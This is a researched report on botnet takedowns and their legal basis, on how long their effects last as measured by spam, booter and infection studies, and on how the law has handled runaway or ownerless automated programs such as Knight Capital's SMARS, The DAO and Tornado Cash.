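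Asking a government before a cleanup lets it exclude hospitals or power plants, where deleting the wrong file could be dangerous, and tell people whom to call if something breaks. The PlugX cleanup also wasn't urgent, since the malware's operators had left and the defenders controlled its only address. But if a program were doing serious damage every hour, a procedure in which most countries don't reply would leave most of the copies running.

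### What national laws allow

Several countries have passed laws that let officials change data on computers they don't own. The Dutch, Australian and Japanese laws are among the clearest. The table gives the rules as each parliament passed them.

| Law | Who approves | What officials may do | Computers abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands, Computer Crime Act III (in force 2019) | A prosecutor, with an investigating judge's permission | Enter a device that a suspect uses, copy data and make it inaccessible | Police need the other country's help once they know where the device is |
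| Australia, Identify and Disrupt Act (2021) | A judge or a member of an administrative tribunal | Add, copy, change or delete data to frustrate serious crime | An official of the other country must consent, unless police can't reasonably find out where the data is |
| Japan, active cyber defense laws (2025) | An independent commission; in urgent cases officials can inform it afterwards | Enter and disable computers used in a serious attack | Officials must consult the foreign minister first |

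The Dutch law requires that a suspect be using the device, so it fits control servers better than victims' computers. In 2010, before the law existed, Dutch police took over 143 servers of the Bredolab botnet and used them to show a warning on victims' computers around the world. Lawyers disagreed about whether Dutch law allowed this.

Australian police can get a data disruption warrant simply to stop a crime, even if they aren't gathering evidence. This avoids the awkwardness that Edgar complained of in the American warrants. Officers may not cause material loss to people who are lawfully using the computer, unless the loss is justified and proportionate. The act set the power to issue these warrants to expire after five years unless Parliament extended it.

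Australia's government also has an emergency power to send in its signals intelligence agency to work on a company's own systems if a cyberattack threatens essential services, such as electricity or hospitals, and the company can't or won't deal with it. The prime minister and the defense minister must both agree. The agency can't legally use this power to attack the hackers' computers.

Japan's laws go furthest because they let police act against a computer that someone is using for an attack without knowing who is responsible, if leaving it alone could cause serious harm. For highly organized attacks on important systems, the prime minister can also order the armed forces to take part. The government plans to have the whole system running in 2027.

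Japan passed its laws in large part because attacks on it mostly come through servers abroad. But consulting Japan's own foreign minister does not give it permission from the country where the server is. The government has said that it could rely on "necessity", a doctrine of international law that can excuse an otherwise unlawful act if the act is the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent danger. That might cover disabling a server that is shutting down a power grid, but it would be hard to apply to a worm like PlugX, which was mostly idle.

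The Dutch and Australian rules on unknown locations would not help much with a cleanup either, because they were written for servers that criminals hide behind services such as Tor. An infected home computer connects from an ordinary internet address, which usually reveals at least the country, so police would know they needed consent.

### When the operator's government won't help

CrowdStrike believes that Sality's operator is in Bashkortostan, a region of Russia. The police have announced no arrests, and The Record notes that the operator may try to rebuild. Russia has never joined the Budapest Convention, largely because it sees Article 32 as a threat to its sovereignty. Russia's constitution also forbids extraditing its citizens.

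Russia's objection follows a dispute over an FBI operation in 2000. The FBI lured two Russian hackers to Seattle with a fake job interview, recorded the passwords they typed, and used them to download files from servers in Russia. An American court accepted the evidence, but in 2002 Russia's security service charged one of the FBI agents with breaking into the servers.

Investigators can wait for a suspect to travel to a country that will extradite him. Spanish police arrested Pyotr Levashov, who ran the Kelihos botnet, in Barcelona in April 2017, and Spain extradited him to the United States the next year. According to CrowdStrike's *Inside the Takedown of ZOMBIE SPIDER and the Kelihos Botnet*, he also ran its predecessor, Waledac, whose operators Microsoft had sued as John Does in 2010. Since 2015 the US has offered $3 million for help in catching Evgeniy Bogachev, whom it accused of running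 Gameover Zeus, but Russia has not handed him over.

Cooperation can also depend on politics. In January 2022 Russia arrested members of the ransomware group REvil and said it had acted at the request of the United States. Six weeks later Russia invaded Ukraine, and its talks with the United States on cybercrime soon ended.

A takedown can go ahead without the operator's government, as it did with Sality, if enough of the servers, domain names and bots are within reach. The operator still keeps the code, the money and the experience, and can put new servers where the previous operation had no partners. KimWolf's operators had already put some of their servers on a network in Saint Petersburg.

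### The UN convention

Russia proposed a different treaty, the United Nations Convention against Cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024. It is the only global treaty of its kind. Russia and China have signed it, but the United States has not. It is not yet in force because it needs 40 ratifications. As of December 4, 2026, 96 countries had signed it and three had ratified it, according to *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (Propp, 2026).

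The three countries that have ratified the UN cybercrime treaty are Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam. All three reject the clause that lets countries take disputes to the International Court of Justice, according to the Dutch government's treaty register (Verdragenbank, *Verdrag van de Verenigde Naties tegen cybercriminaliteit*). None of the four countries that acted against Sality is on the register's list of signatories, whose latest entry is from July 2026. Russia's government planned to send the treaty to parliament by the end of 2026 and to ratify it with reservations, according to Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against 'extremism'* (2026).

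If the convention takes effect, it will give countries outside the Budapest system a way to request evidence and suspects from one another. A country that refuses to extradite its own citizen would have to consider prosecuting that person at home. But governments could still refuse requests they thought would harm their sovereignty or security. The treaty also doesn't entitle a country to do police work on another's territory, so it would not support the French cleanup of computers in Peru.

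Governments are already arguing about expanding the UN Cybercrime Convention. *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) describes a Russian draft protocol that covers extremism, "public disorder" and criminal uses of AI, and would add powers for electronic surveillance and undercover work online. China wants to criminalize intentionally spreading false information with AI, and to hold companies liable if they should have known that criminals were using their services. The European Union, Britain, Norway and New Zealand want evidence of a gap in existing law before any new crimes are added.

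Critics have good reason to worry about these drafts, because a duty to help foreign police could mean helping them enforce repressive laws. A country that agreed to remove "extremist" programs at another's request might have to delete a messaging app that dissidents use. For the same reason, the United States and its allies are unlikely to accept a general duty to delete software on request, even if everyone agreed that some programs were dangerous. UN members will meet in January 2027 to consider whether to negotiate the protocol.

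## Do botnets stay down after a takedown?

A botnet can return within a month of a lawful, well-coordinated takedown. Agencies usually announce their results the day the servers go offline, so the announcements don't show how long the effect lasts. Of the researchers who checked later, some counted the spam or attack traffic that still arrived, some looked for new control servers, and some counted infected machines. A takedown can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

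### Spam after twelve takedowns

*Analyzing and Modeling Longitudinal Security Data*, by Edwards, Hofmeyr and colleagues, studied 127 billion messages sent to a spam trap over ten years. A spam trap is a domain whose email addresses nobody has ever published or used, so everything sent to it is spam. For each of 260 internet providers in 60 countries, the study counted the IP addresses that sent spam each week and divided by the provider's number of customers.

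They then built a statistical model that predicts each week's figure, mostly from the week before. To measure a takedown's effect, they added a separate term for the week it happened and for each week after. If the coefficients of these terms are β₀, β₁ and so on, the cumulative change in spam is e^(β₀ + β₁ + …) − 1. For example, a first-week coefficient of −0.226 means spam fell by about 20%.

| Target | Date | Action | First week | After six weeks |
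|---|---|---|---|---|
| McColo | Nov 2008 | Communications cut | −17.4% | +44.6% |
| Mariposa | Dec 2009 | Control servers taken over | +35.8% | +34.8% |
| Waledac | Mar 2010 | Communications cut | not significant | −3.5% |
| Spamit.com | Oct 2010 | Closed by its owners | not significant | +6.1% |
| Bredolab (with Spamit.com) | Oct 2010 | Seizure and arrest | −11.8% | −17.2% |
| Rustock | Mar 2011 | Seizure | −20.2% | −13.9% |
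| Coreflood (with Rustock) | Apr 2011 | Communications cut | −7.3% | +13.8% |
| Kelihos | Sep 2011 | Communications cut | +6.4% | +31.6% |
| Kelihos variant | Apr 2012 | Communications cut | not significant | +30.1% |
| Hermes-Carberp | Jun 2012 | Arrest | +21.4% | +9.0% |
| Grum (with Hermes-Carberp) | Jul 2012 | Communications cut | −11.3% | +49.4% |
| Virut | Jan 2013 | Communications cut | −21.7% | +113.8% |

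Spam fell in the first week after six of the twelve takedowns. Only the Waledac, Bredolab and Rustock takedowns still showed a reduction six weeks later. Edwards and colleagues found no further effect from any of them beyond six weeks.

Police physically seized servers in the Bredolab and Rustock cases, which may be why the drop lasted. But the model could not separate the effects of two takedowns within six weeks of each other. The Bredolab figure therefore includes the effect of Spamit.com's closure four weeks earlier, and the combined figure for Rustock and Coreflood shows a rise.

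A Microsoft employee who tracked spam at the company concluded in *What do my stats say on Waledac's takedown?* (2010) that the takedown of the Waledac botnet hadn't made much of an impact. The employee had at first seen a drop in spam from the Rustock botnet that coincided with the takedown, but a fault in a reporting script had caused it.

The increases call for more caution. Taking Virut offline surely did not double the world's spam, and the model's estimate probably includes the effect of something else that happened in those weeks. Coreflood stole passwords, so there was little reason to expect its removal to affect spam. The data also come from a single spam trap, which may have caught spam from only some spammers.

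A botnet can also stay down while total spam rises. Microsoft's *Researchers knock out the Grum botnet* explains that machines infected with Grum could not switch to a new control server, so its operators would have had to rebuild it from scratch. Even so, spam was 49% higher six weeks later, presumably because spammers had other botnets to use.

Spam declined steeply after 2010, but Edwards and colleagues think takedowns were probably not the main reason. Email companies had improved their filters. In 2011 researchers showed that a few banks processed most of the payments for goods advertised in spam, and Visa soon tightened its rules for merchants. The evidence for these causes is mostly that their timing fits the decline, but both would have made spam less profitable whichever botnet sent it.

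### Attacks for hire

Booters are websites where anybody can order a denial-of-service attack, often for a few dollars a month. On December 14, 2022, the FBI seized 49 domains belonging to 48 booters, about half of those then operating. On May 5, 2023, it seized 13 more domains belonging to 11 booters, nine of which had also had domains seized in December. Britain's National Crime Agency also set up fake booters that warned anyone who registered.

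Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) had unusually good data on what followed for *Assessing the Aftermath*. Some of them had helped the police choose targets, and the researchers hosted the page that visitors to the seized domains saw. They also had four separate records of attacks: two from networks of decoy servers, one from the security company NETSCOUT and one from the booters' own published totals.

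After the first wave of takedowns, 25 of the 48 booters came back, half of those within 19 hours. All 11 booters taken down in the second wave came back, typically within two days. The median time operators took to get a new domain working fell from eight hours to two.

After the first wave of takedowns, attacks recorded by one decoy network fell from about 45,000 a week to 25,000, and those recorded by the other fell from 80,000 to 40,000. The volume recovered within about six weeks. The drop may overstate the effect of the takedowns, because attacks often dip around Christmas. Two of the four records had shown a significant drop the previous Christmas, when there was no takedown. The second wave had no statistically significant effect in any of the four records.

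The seizures hurt the booters they hit. Those that returned got 80–90% fewer visits than before, and 23 never reopened. One operator advertised the site's source code for sale, and another looked for freelance programming work. But customers evidently found other suppliers. The two largest booters, which claimed over half of all attacks, survived both waves.

### Why partial seizures fail

Operators often keep control of a botnet after a takedown because the defenders missed some of its domain names. In *Beheading Hydras*, Nadji, Antonakakis and colleagues developed a way to look for the missed names. They used a log of domain lookups at a large North American internet provider, which records the servers each name pointed to on each day. They took the names in a court order, found the servers those names had pointed to in the week before the takedown, and then found every other name that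 had pointed to the same servers. They narrowed the list to names that known malware had contacted or that an automated scoring system rated as suspicious.

They judged a takedown by dividing the median number of daily lookups for these names by the median for the names the defenders had dealt with. A ratio well above one suggests that the defenders missed a lot.

The worst result came from Microsoft's 2012 action against Nitol, a botnet that used many names under the domain 3322.org. A court gave Microsoft control of the whole domain, and Microsoft redirected the names it considered malicious to a sinkhole. But the botnet's servers also had names under other domains. Names that known malware used got 13.8 times as many lookups as the ones Microsoft had redirected. Microsoft also had to keep answering lookups for every name under 3322.org that it had not redirected, so any malicious ones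 it had missed got better DNS service than before.

These ratios are probably too high, because unrelated criminals may rent space on the same server, and some of the extra names would then have belonged to other operations. The comparison still shows where to look for more names, and a court order that lists only the names investigators already know will tend to miss some.

After the 2011 takedown of Kelihos, lookups for the domain names in the court order stopped at once, and hardly any other domain that known malware used still worked. But the malware had a peer-to-peer channel to fall back on, and new versions soon appeared. Nadji and colleagues therefore recommend testing malware for such backups before a takedown. They run it in a laboratory, answer its lookups as if none of its domains existed, and count how many addresses it tries. They then repeat the test for twice as long. If the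 malware keeps trying new addresses, it has a domain generation algorithm or a peer-to-peer channel.

One study concluded that defenders could probably stop 42 of 45 botnets active in April 2013 by targeting only their domain names. The share would be lower today, since botnets such as KimWolf have moved their directories to blockchains. Even in 2013, success depended on the companies involved, including domain registrars. The operators of Mariposa, a botnet of about 600,000 machines, bribed a registrar to return control of their domain names.

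### Emotet

Emotet had a far more thorough takedown than any of these, and it still came back. The malware usually arrived as an email attachment, and its operators sold other criminals, including ransomware gangs, access to the infected computers. Nextgov's *Justice Notches Major Win with Global Botnet Takedown* (2021) reports that the FBI became involved in 2017, after an infection disabled a North Carolina school district's network for weeks and cost the district $1.4 million.

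In January 2021, authorities in eight countries took control of Emotet's several hundred servers, Eurojust's *World’s most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021) announced. The investigators had got inside the system that sent Emotet's updates to infected computers. According to ASIS International's *Global Law Enforcement Effort Takes Down EMOTET*, they replaced the malware on those servers with a file that cut each computer off from the botnet. The computers then contacted police servers, The Record's *Global Operation Takes Down Part of Emotet, ‘World’s Most Dangerous Malware’* reported. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* reports more than 1.6 million infected computers over the nine and a half months before the operation.

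The replacement file, which German federal police had written, also contained a timer that uninstalled Emotet on April 25, 2021, from every computer that had received the file. The three-month delay gave investigators time to collect evidence and warn victims. The police therefore took the control servers and the update system first, then removed the program itself.

The authorities had not caught most of the people behind the botnet. OCCRP's *Europol* (2021) reported that Ukrainian police raided a home and identified two Ukrainians who had taken part. That January, according to a newsletter reposted by the security company Proofpoint, experts thought it was too early to judge the operation, because hackers had often recovered quickly from earlier ones and many lived in countries such as Russia that wouldn't help to arrest them.

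In mid-November 2021, nearly ten months after the seizure, researchers saw computers infected with Trickbot downloading a new version of Emotet. Enough of Trickbot had survived Microsoft's 2020 lawsuit to supply Emotet with new victims. By March 2022 the new Emotet had infected about 130,000 computers. It sent spam, with long breaks, until at least the spring of 2023.

As far as anyone knows, the operators had not recovered any of their old machines. They didn't need to, because they still had the source code and partners who could sell them access to other people's computers.

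Danabot and Lumma, two programs that steal passwords, followed the same pattern more recently. Operation Endgame took down Danabot's servers in May 2025, and US prosecutors charged 16 people, but a new version was in use by November. Also in May 2025, Microsoft and the US Justice Department took about 2,300 domains from Lumma, which had infected some 394,000 computers in two months. Lumma attacks had returned to roughly their usual level by July. They dropped again that autumn, after somebody published personal details of the people said to be running Lumma, and many of its customers moved to rivals such as StealC.

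### How fast infected machines disappear

Conficker's author never regained control of most of the infected machines, so the takedown was a success if judged by who controls the botnet. Because no operator was adding machines or repairing the malware, researchers could also study cleanup unusually clearly. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) used the sinkhole's logs from February 2009 to September 2014 to measure how fast the infections disappeared in 62 countries.

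A German home connection typically got a new internet address every day, while a Dutch one could keep the same address for months. This difference would have skewed the comparison between countries, so Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten counted the addresses that contacted the sinkhole in an average hour and divided each country's count by its number of broadband subscribers.

Conficker infections followed a similar curve everywhere. They rose, levelled off, and then fell by a nearly constant percentage each week. The peak typically came in the last weeks of 2010, almost two years after defenders had started blocking the worm's domain names. The worm could copy itself without commands, so it kept spreading until it ran out of vulnerable machines.

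After the peak, the number of infected machines after t weeks is roughly N(t) = H·e^(−γt), where H is the number at the peak and γ is the decay rate. The median country had a γ of 0.009 a week, which works out as follows:

- In a year, the number of infected machines falls by 1 − e^(−0.009 × 52), or 37%.
- It takes ln 2 / 0.009, or about 77 weeks, for the number to halve.
- Of a million infected machines, about 9,300 are left after ten years.
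- Getting from a million machines down to one takes ln(1,000,000) / 0.009, or about 1,535 weeks. That is nearly 30 years.

In the slowest countries γ was about 0.005, which raises the last figure to 53 years. These figures are not forecasts, because the rate could change and old computers eventually break. But the curve fitted the data closely for several years, and nearly a million machines were still infected six years after the outbreak.

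Several countries, including Germany, Japan and Australia, had set up national centres to speed up cleanup. The centres collected data on infected machines, passed it to internet providers and helped customers clean their computers. Asghari and colleagues compared how quickly infections declined in countries with and without such centres and found no detectable difference (p = 0.54, meaning that if the centres had no effect, a gap at least as large would appear by chance more than half the time). With only a handful of centres to compare, the test could have missed a modest benefit, but the result makes a large one unlikely.

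The centres in Germany and the Netherlands had sent Conficker data to providers, so the providers may not have acted on it. A botnet that nobody controlled must have looked like a low priority. Two North American providers that did warn customers said some ignored repeated notices and others were soon infected again.

Leaving the machines alone was a mistake, because a computer that Conficker could infect was often open to other malware too. Asghari and colleagues compared their Conficker data with data from the sinkhole for Gameover Zeus, which stole bank passwords, and found that 15% of the Gameover Zeus IP addresses also appeared in the Conficker data. A computer's IP address can change, which could inflate that overlap, but it was still 6% when the researchers compared the lists day by day.

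National wealth and habits mattered more than the centres did. Countries where people used more unlicensed software had much higher peak rates of Conficker infection, probably because many of them turned off automatic updates for fear of disabling their copies. Unlicensed software use and a country's general level of computer development together explained 78% of the variation in peak infections per vulnerable computer. In many countries Conficker also disappeared more slowly than the old versions of Windows it ran on, so people with infected computers were replacing them later than others were.

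Finland was the exception, with consistently low infection rates. Its providers, telecom regulator and national response team had been working together since 2005 to notify infected customers and clean up their machines.

### Mozi, a botnet that nobody runs

Mozi has had no operator for about two years and is still spreading. It appeared in 2019 and infects routers, video recorders and similar devices by guessing weak passwords or using known security holes. Unlike Mirai, it needs no central loader, because each infected device keeps a copy of the malware and passes it directly to the next. The devices find one another through the same system BitTorrent uses to share files.

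In late 2023, somebody sent devices infected with Mozi an update that stopped the malware and replaced it. Nobody knows whether the update came from Mozi's creators or from the Chinese authorities. News reports described the shutdown as a complete takedown.

In *MoZombie*, Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen looked for devices still infected with Mozi during 2025. They accepted any connection to about two thousand unused internet addresses to catch infected devices trying to break in, and they crawled the devices' peer lists. On an average day they found 12,501 infected devices. Earlier studies had put the figure at 10,000–20,000 in 2019 and about 17,000 in 2022. Mozi is clearly not dying out quickly, but because the studies used different methods, these figures don't show that the kill command achieved nothing.

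The survivors were spread over many countries, including China, India, Brazil, Russia, Iran and Algeria. Pakistan's count rose suddenly in September 2025, mostly at one internet provider, where it went from 4 infected addresses to 1,014. Most of the new attacks from there used an old vulnerability in a Netgear router. Mohammed and colleagues suspect somebody had connected a batch of outdated devices.

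Half of all Mozi infections lasted less than about ten and a half hours, and the average was two days. To stay at 12,500 devices, then, Mozi must infect several thousand a day. It spreads through vulnerabilities that have been public for years, the newest from 2022. People keep connecting equipment that is already out of date, and manufacturers have stopped issuing patches for some of it, which would explain how Mozi keeps going. Without that supply of vulnerable devices, a worm that gains no new exploits should in theory fade as owners patch or replace their equipment.

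Mohammed and colleagues found no new versions of the malware and no new instructions, so nobody seems to be maintaining it. The most common instructions are still for devices to report to a domain that is registered but offline. If the malware's creators returned, they could probably regain control of the devices.

Defenders have few good targets in Mozi. It spread from 165,989 addresses, while another botnet that Mohammed and colleagues tracked for comparison spread its malware from seven servers, which a court could order offline. Mozi's peer network does have a weak point, since 83 devices stayed online for the whole study and 71% of the others had them on their peer lists. Removing those 83 would make it harder for anyone to send Mozi new commands, but it probably wouldn't stop the spread, because an infected device can find and infect its neighbours without consulting its peer list.

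### What makes a result last

Nobody has compared takedowns in a controlled way, so the evidence on what works comes mostly from individual cases.

Arrests seem to help most when one person runs the botnet. eWeek's *Botnet Takedowns* lists Mega-D, a spam botnet, as presumed dead after the FBI arrested Oleg Nikolaenko in late 2010. Kelihos came back after takedowns in 2011 and 2012 but not after April 2017, when Spanish police arrested its operator, Levashov, while the FBI was redirecting the botnet's machines. Larger groups are harder to stop with arrests. Russian authorities arrested people behind the banking malware Dyre in Moscow in November 2015, and Trickbot, which closely resembled it, appeared the following year. Arrests also tend to happen where police are cooperating well, and that alone would make a takedown more likely to succeed.

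Cutting off all of a botnet's control channels keeps the operator from getting the old machines back. This worked for most of Conficker's machines and for Emotet's. But it can't stop someone who has the code from building another botnet, so a takedown lasts only if the operator gives up or goes to prison. *Marked for Disruption* used download records from 12 million computers to examine three malware operations that authorities had targeted in late 2015. All three continued, in some cases from different servers. The paper also warns that operators who escape prosecution often build new botnets that are harder to take down.

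Patching is the only one of these measures that also works against a program with no operator. Asghari and colleagues consider automatic updates one of the strongest tools because they reach people who ignore warnings, and recommend providing them to users of unlicensed software too. Most devices infected by Mozi don't get automatic updates, and for many of them the realistic fix is to throw the device away.

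The evidence that repeated takedowns work is mixed. The second wave against booters had no measurable effect on attacks, and the operators had learned to recover faster. But months after the March 2026 seizures, Aisuru was still issuing only a third as many attack commands as before, while network companies and police continued to act against it. Repeated action probably keeps a botnet less active for as long as the action continues.

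### Are temporary takedowns worth it?

People who carry out takedowns rarely expect them to be permanent, and they argue that a takedown can be worthwhile even if the botnet returns. Based on data from a single decoy network, the first wave of booter seizures may have prevented up to 120,000 attacks (20,000 a week for six weeks). Ukrainian police estimated that Emotet had caused $2.5 billion in damage since 2014, or around $30 million a month. At that rate, the ten months it was offline would have prevented about $300 million in damage. The real saving was surely smaller, since ransomware gangs could buy access from other suppliers, but even a far smaller saving could have covered the cost of the operation.

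Vu and colleagues add that repeated disruption makes a criminal service less reliable, harder to advertise and more tiresome to run. Booters are a problem largely because teenagers with no technical skill can use them. Vu and colleagues would count takedowns as a success if only skilled attackers remained in the market, even though attacks would continue.

This is a good argument for acting, but it doesn't show that seizures are the best way to spend the money. From December 2017 to June 2018, the National Crime Agency bought Google advertisements telling people in Britain who searched for booters that denial-of-service attacks were illegal. The advertisements cost a few thousand pounds, and attacks on British targets stopped growing for six months while they kept rising elsewhere. The effect disappeared soon after the advertisements ended, but it lasted longer than the effect of either wave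 of seizures.

Temporary takedowns also show operators which weaknesses to fix. After defenders blocked the 250 domain names Conficker used each day, its author raised the number to 50,000 and added a peer-to-peer channel. The time gained is most useful if defenders patch machines or find the operators before the botnet returns.

The argument about raising costs also assumes there is an owner who can be discouraged. A booter owner can decide that the business is no longer worth the trouble, as some did in 2023. Mozi has no owner, and it will keep spreading as long as people connect devices it can infect.

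## What has the law done about automated agents that were lawful, or that nobody owned?

Courts and regulators have also dealt with automated programs that began as ordinary business or open experiments, unlike the botnets, which were illegal from the moment of release. Knight Capital, a stockbroker, owned its trading program and still took 45 minutes to stop it. Thousands of investors jointly governed The DAO, an investment fund that consisted of code. Nobody can change the core of Tornado Cash, a program that hides where cryptocurrency came from.

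### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

In 2012 Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in shares listed in the United States. One of its programs, SMARS, took customers' orders, split them into smaller "child" orders and sent those to the exchanges. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, investigated a fault that occurred in SMARS on August 1 of that year and described it in detail in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

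SMARS still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter stopped Power Peg from sending more child orders once the customer's order had been filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and never tested whether Power Peg still worked. In July 2012 Knight installed new code that was meant to replace Power Peg and reused the setting that had once switched it on. A technician forgot to copy the new code to one of the eight servers, and nobody checked.

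When the market opened on August 1, seven servers worked correctly. Orders that reached the eighth switched on Power Peg, which kept trading because it no longer had a counter to stop it. It turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy and had mistakenly sold $3.15 billion of others. Getting out of these positions cost it more than $460 million, or over $10 million for each minute the program ran.

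Knight could have disconnected its own servers at any time, but its staff didn't know what was wrong. The system had sent 97 emails mentioning a Power Peg error before the market opened, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. Senior staff saw a huge position building up in one account, but couldn't tell where it was coming from because the account collected trades from several sources. The monitoring screen lagged when trading was heavy and didn't display the limits. Knight had no written procedure for such an emergency, so its technicians tried to find the bug while the program was still trading. They guessed that the new code was the cause and removed it from the seven healthy servers, which then started running Power Peg too.

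The SEC charged Knight under the market access rule of 2010, which requires brokers to have controls that stop orders from reaching an exchange if they are erroneous or would take the firm past a set financial limit. Knight had given the account involved a $2 million limit but hadn't connected it to anything that could stop an order, although one of its trading groups had an automatic shutdown for some strategies. Knight paid $12 million without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC (2013) called the case its first enforcement action under the rule.

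### Off switches and circuit breakers

The market access rule doesn't mention an off switch, but the SEC criticized Knight for having no procedure to halt SMARS when it malfunctioned. WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* includes controls that halt a malfunctioning system in its list of what other brokers should have.

European Union law has been more explicit since January 2018. A firm that trades by algorithm must have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of its outstanding orders on every exchange. Its compliance staff must be able to use this function themselves or be in direct contact at all times with somebody who can. That would not have been enough for Knight, because most of the damage came from orders that exchanges had already carried out. Another EU requirement fits Knight's case better: after a strategy has run a set number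 of times, the system must shut off automatically and stay off until a designated employee turns it back on. Power Peg would have reached such a limit within moments, even if nobody understood the fault.

After the crash of October 1987, US regulators and exchanges also introduced circuit breakers, which halt trading on every US stock exchange at once. Under the current rules, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7% below the previous day's close. A fall of 13% causes another pause, and a fall of 20% closes the market for the day. The two pauses don't apply late in the afternoon. All the exchanges have to stop together, since otherwise traders would move to whichever stayed open. The circuit breakers halted trading four times in March 2020. Knight's mistakes didn't trigger them, because they affected 154 stocks but barely moved the index.

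Circuit breakers are probably the most reliable collective shutdown anywhere. The exchanges are few and licensed, and they agreed on the trigger in advance, so nobody has to persuade them or work out who is at fault when it is reached. The Conficker volunteers, by contrast, had three weeks to ask more than 100 registries for help. But a circuit breaker stops every lawful trader along with the faulty program. People accept that for 15 minutes in a market, but they would be much less willing to accept it across the internet.

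### The DAO

The DAO, short for "decentralized autonomous organization", started in April 2016 on Ethereum, a blockchain that stores programs, called smart contracts, as well as payments. A smart contract runs when somebody sends it a transaction, and thousands of computers carry out the same steps and record the same result. The DAO was a set of these contracts for investing money. People sent it ether, Ethereum's currency, and received tokens that let them vote on what to fund. It had no directors or offices. Within about a month it held ether worth around $150 million.

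A member who disagreed with the majority could leave and take a share of the money. The fund's contract first moved the member's share into a new "child" fund, then paid out any reward the member had earned, then reduced the member's balance to zero. On June 17, 2016, an attacker collected the reward with a smart contract that responded to each payment by submitting another request to leave. Each new request arrived before the fund's contract had reduced the balance, so the fund's contract moved the same share again. The attacker drained about 3.6 million ether, nearly a third of the fund.

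The DAO's rules kept the attacker from withdrawing money from the child fund for about four weeks. Volunteers used the time to drain most of The DAO's remaining ether to safety by the attacker's method. Ethereum's developers first proposed that the computers maintaining the ledger refuse transactions involving the stolen money. They dropped the plan when researchers found that attackers could exploit it to overload the network.

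The alternative was to change the ledger. Developers published a new version of Ethereum's software that, at a particular block on July 20, would move all The DAO's ether into a contract from which investors could get refunds. Nobody could order anyone to install it. In an informal poll weighted by ether held, 87% of the vote was in favor, though the voters held only about 5% of all ether. Most of the people running the network installed the new version, and investors got their money back.

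A minority refused. The DAO's promoters had told investors that its code was the definitive statement of its terms, and an anonymous letter, supposedly from the attacker, argued that using a function the code provided wasn't theft. Many of the objectors didn't care for the attacker but thought a ledger was worthless if a majority could rewrite it. The minority kept running the old software, and a few days later a cryptocurrency exchange started trading the old chain's coins, which made that chain profitable to maintain. The attacker kept the money on the old chain, which is now called Ethereum Classic and is still running.

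The fork worked as a remedy for the investors because they cared about the version of the ledger that most people used. It could not remove the program from computers whose owners wanted to keep it. That hardly matters for stolen money, since coins on a chain few people use are worth much less, but it would matter for a program that does damage wherever it runs. The SEC investigated The DAO afterwards and concluded in 2017 that its tokens were securities, but it brought no charges.

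### Tornado Cash and the sanctions of 2022

Anyone can follow payments on Ethereum from one account to the next. Tornado Cash, which a group of developers launched in 2019, hides the link between accounts. A user deposits, say, 100 ether into a pool that also holds many other people's deposits, and receives a secret key. The user can later use the key to withdraw 100 ether to a new account, and nobody can see which deposit it came from. The more people use the pool, the harder it is to match a withdrawal to a deposit.

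At first, Tornado Cash's developers could update its pool contracts. In 2020 they held a "trusted setup ceremony" with more than 1,100 participants and permanently gave up that ability. At least 20 contracts became immutable, meaning nobody can change them, delete them or keep anyone from using them. Other parts of Tornado Cash could still be changed, including a registry of "relayers", who pay a user's transaction fees so that paying them doesn't reveal the user's identity.

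On August 8, 2022, the U.S. Treasury (2022) imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash, making it illegal for Americans to use. The Treasury said people had laundered over $7 billion through the program, including $455 million stolen by the Lazarus Group, a North Korean hacking team. The $7 billion seems to be roughly everything users had ever deposited. The analysis firm Elliptic put the criminal part at about $1.5 billion.

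The contracts kept running, but the sanctions had a large effect on the people and companies around them. The website went offline, and the code-hosting service GitHub removed the project. Many companies that assemble new Ethereum blocks began excluding transactions that involved Tornado Cash. At the peak, in November 2022, nearly four-fifths of new blocks came through services that did this. Even then, the transactions were delayed rather than stopped. If four-fifths of blocks exclude a transaction, it has a one-in-five chance of getting into each new block. Ethereum adds a block about every 12 seconds, so the average wait is about a minute.

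Deposits fell steeply after the sanctions because most people don't want to break the law for the sake of privacy. The sanctions deterred lawful users much more than the North Koreans they were aimed at.

### Why the Fifth Circuit said the contracts were not property

Six Tornado Cash users sued the Treasury Department. One had used it to donate to Ukraine without attracting Russian hackers, and another had started using it after somebody connected his cryptocurrency to his home address. They lost in the trial court, but in November 2024 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for them in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, in an opinion by Judge Willett.

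The sanctions law dates from 1977 and lets the president block "property" in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. Willett took the word in its ordinary sense, as something a person can own. An owner has at least some control over a thing and can keep others from using it. Willett concluded that the immutable contracts aren't property because nobody can do either with them. He added that the sanctions didn't stop the North Koreans from getting their money out.

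The Treasury had a broader definition of property in its own regulations, which included "contracts" and "services" of any kind. Willett rejected both arguments:

- A contract needs at least two parties. The trial judge had compared the program to a vending machine, which makes an offer to anyone with a coin. Willett answered that a vending machine has an owner who can restock it or unplug it, and that nobody can unplug Tornado Cash.
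- A service involves human effort. The contracts are tools that people use in providing or obtaining a service, and they do nothing until a user sends them a deposit or a key.

The Treasury also argued that Tornado Cash made money from the contracts. But the relayers' fees went through the changeable registry, and Willett found no evidence that any foreign national had received any of them. He admitted that leaving uncontrollable technology outside the sanctions law had real disadvantages, but said Congress had to fix them.

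On this reasoning, developers can put a harmful program beyond the reach of the sanctions law by giving up control of it, which is an odd incentive. But the ruling covers only one statute and the immutable contracts, and Willett left open whether Tornado Cash as an organization could be a target. The contracts are also unusual because they are on a blockchain, whereas whoever controls the machine running an ordinary program can delete that program. Software whose owner has disappeared can still be owned, so the ruling wouldn't protect it.

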